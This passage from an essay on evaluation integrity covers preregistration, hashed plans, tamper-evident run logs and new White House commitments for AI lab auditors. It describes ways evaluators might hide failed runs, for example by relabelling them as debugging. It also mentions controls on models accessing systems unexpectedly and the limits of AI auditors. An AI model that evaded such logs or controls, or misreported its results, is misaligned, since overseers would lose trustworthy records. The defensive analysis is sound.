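Evaluators could fill in every item carelessly or dishonestly. In the Danish audit, most trialists who answered the questionnaire wrongly denied having unreported outcomes, and the auditors found the omissions only because ethics committees had the protocols on file. An evaluator who writes the plan after the test can hide a dropped condition by leaving it out of the plan.

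Preregistration makes it harder to omit results unnoticed, because it fixes the plan before the results exist. The Network considers it best practice, and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before gaining access to the model. A draft results table is particularly useful because any cell still empty at the end marks a missing result.

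An internal plan helps an honest team, but outsiders can rely on it only if someone else has a dated copy. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* therefore recommends that trial reports give the name of the public registry, the trial's number, the date of registration and where to find the protocol. An evaluator with a sensitive plan could instead file it with an auditor or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text.

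A vague preregistered plan, such as one to test "relevant models", leaves evaluators nearly as much freedom as having no plan. But evaluators need to be able to change the plan, for example to repair a broken task. They should record the date and reason for each change so that readers can see which changes came after the results.

Evaluators can use automatic logs to show whether they followed the plan. The software would create a numbered entry before each attempt and complete it when the attempt ends. A crashed attempt would leave an unfinished entry, and a deleted entry would leave a gap in the numbering. Pawel and colleagues recommend similar precautions for simulation studies, including code that catches errors, saves intermediate results and identifies every repetition.

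The label that separates debugging runs from final ones is the weak point, because an evaluator who could change it after seeing the result might reclassify an unwelcome run as debugging. The software should therefore lock the label before each run begins.

Someone also has to read the logs, and both people and AI systems can miss problems in them. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested was unreliable even with the logs and code. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one of four serious incidents. A log also doesn't include runs made on another system. An auditor could check for those by comparing the log with the model provider's record of requests or the computing bill.

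### The December 2026 deadlines for auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, have now agreed to hire external auditors. They have until December 31 to hire the auditors and set up internal safety teams, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 4 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

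*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other commitments. The companies are to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of December and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

None of these commitments mentions failed runs, untested models or unreported results. The White House describes the controls as a way to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which concerns how models behave, not how completely companies report their tests. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline.

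The companies have not yet hired the auditors or set the standards, so they could still add such reporting. An auditor's contract could include access to evaluation plans, run logs and the list of models considered for each test. Without that access, an auditor might see success rates of 8.2% for P and 6.0% for Q and have no reason to ask about Q's 100 lost attempts.
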